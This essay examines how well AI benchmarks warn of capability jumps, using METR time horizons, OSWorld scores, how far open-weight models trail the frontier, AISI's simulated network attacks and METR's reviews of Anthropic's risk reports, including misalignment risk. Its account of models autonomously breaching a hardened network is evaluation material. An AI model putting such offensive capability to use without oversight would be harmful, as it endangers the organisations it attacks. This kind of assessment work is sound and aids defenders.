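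These uncertainties greatly affect forecasts. A 12-hour horizon in February 2026 is 3.8 doublings away from a month of work. Models would reach a month-long horizon in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in June 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months. If the true horizon in February 2026 was between 5 and 66 hours, the date at the faster pace could fall anywhere from August 2026 (for 66 hours) to November 2027 (for 5 hours).

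In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added a notice on 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warns readers there not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can also take a month off from their jobs.

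A model's time horizon on one skill is also a poor guide to its horizon on another. Using the same method, METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen (METR, 2026).

### Fast saturation as a warning

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that although a test's maximum score limits how much ability it can measure, the test can still show how quickly models reach that score. Agents matched the students' score on OSWorld in under two years, sooner than the median forecaster had expected. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a model released a month after the benchmark more than doubled the previous best completion rate.

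Someone outside the AI companies could have concluded from this free, public evidence that agents may do routinely in two years what they mostly fail at today. Two years is enough time for a company to improve its security. The conclusion holds up fairly well despite the benchmarks' flaws, because agents also improved on live websites and at longer jobs.

I think this is the best case for the scores, but it supports general preparation and little else.

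 It would not have told a power company which weakness an agent might exploit first, or when.

### Old tests for slower models

A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still show when other models reach the leaders' earlier scores. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The scores below come from the official OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces. Both models in each row had the same step budget.

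| Anthropic model | Score and date | Open-weight model | Score and date | Time between entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9%, 28 July 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 44.9%, 1 October 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9%, 31 October 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3%, 31 January 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1%, 8 March 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1%, 20 April 2026 | 6 weeks |

The dates are from the leaderboard entries, which can be later than a model's release. Counting from the releases of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the first two gaps were about four months. Either way, anyone worried about what Sonnet 4.5 could do on a desktop had until about the end of January, when a model with similar scores became free to download.

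Models with matching scores don't necessarily have the same general ability, though. On the same day as Kimi K2.6, a specialised computer-use model called Holo3 joined the leaderboard at 80.4%, well above every general model then listed. Its training may have made it excellent at this kind of task but not as good at others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used older hacking tests in the same way. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed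 models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

AISI's results also show why a coding benchmark can't be used this way for hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, scored 96.4% in Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Claude Opus 5. But in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was released. A defender who tracked only SWE-bench would have thought that DeepSeek V4 Pro was already about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 5, and that there was no time left to prepare.

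### The jump that ordinary tasks missed

Missing a sudden improvement would be a more serious mistake for a company's network security. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to take it over. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

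AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

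The figures that OpenAI published for the two earlier models show how little of this was visible in some ordinary benchmarks.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
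| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled software does | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Exploiting recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The DeepSWE scores are too close to separate the two models. SWE-bench Verified could not have separated them either, because Sol had already scored 96.2% on it in Vals AI's tests. Terminal-Bench did show a large improvement, so ordinary tasks detected some of the change. Astra's Terminal-Bench score showed that it was a strong agent, but not that it was unusually good at hacking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored close to Astra on Terminal-Bench, at 55.8%, but only about the same as Sol on ExploitGym, at 30.4%.

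The change was probably less sudden than the Zero Energy results suggested. An agent must complete the whole attack to succeed, so steady progress on the individual steps can take it from never succeeding to always succeeding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results at several levels of difficulty. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". Sol's partial successes on these direct tests of hacking were a warning that a better model might do much more.

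Even testing the dangerous skill directly doesn't guarantee enough warning. In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company, AISI warned that tests on undefended networks would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra had been available since September and OpenAI had already given it a Critical rating, so AISI's result confirmed an existing warning.

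It also doesn't show that Astra could break into any company it chose. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

### What decisions rest on now

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company observes the necessary speed-up or expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did not cite a benchmark score that had passed a set level.

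METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

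This estimate still used benchmarks, since METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

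When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, so that the comparison would understate that progress. The factor of two is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but far from precise.

In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic declared the crossing almost four months late.

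METR's October review dealt with another danger, that models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. Like other rule-out arguments, this one depends on showing that a model can't do something, which becomes harder with every test that saturates.

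### What outsiders can no longer check

Private evidence is better than a leaderboard for judging acceleration inside a company, because it covers models the public hasn't seen and work that no benchmark imitates. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace, while the internal models show continuing acceleration. METR's result surprised well-informed people, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

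But outsiders can't check this evidence for mistakes. Because SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, an independent reviewer was able to find serious faults in it a day after OpenAI had recommended it. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, especially if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of data they can't see.

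METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described it as plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, which readers of the public version could not do. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

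They are also hard to use for comparing companies. Anyone can look up Anthropic's and Moonshot AI's models on the same OSWorld leaderboard, but METR's eleven weeks of interviews and internal data cover only Anthropic. A company's own account could be biased in either direction, since a low estimate of acceleration may help it avoid restrictions and a high one may impress the investors who read its S-1 filing.
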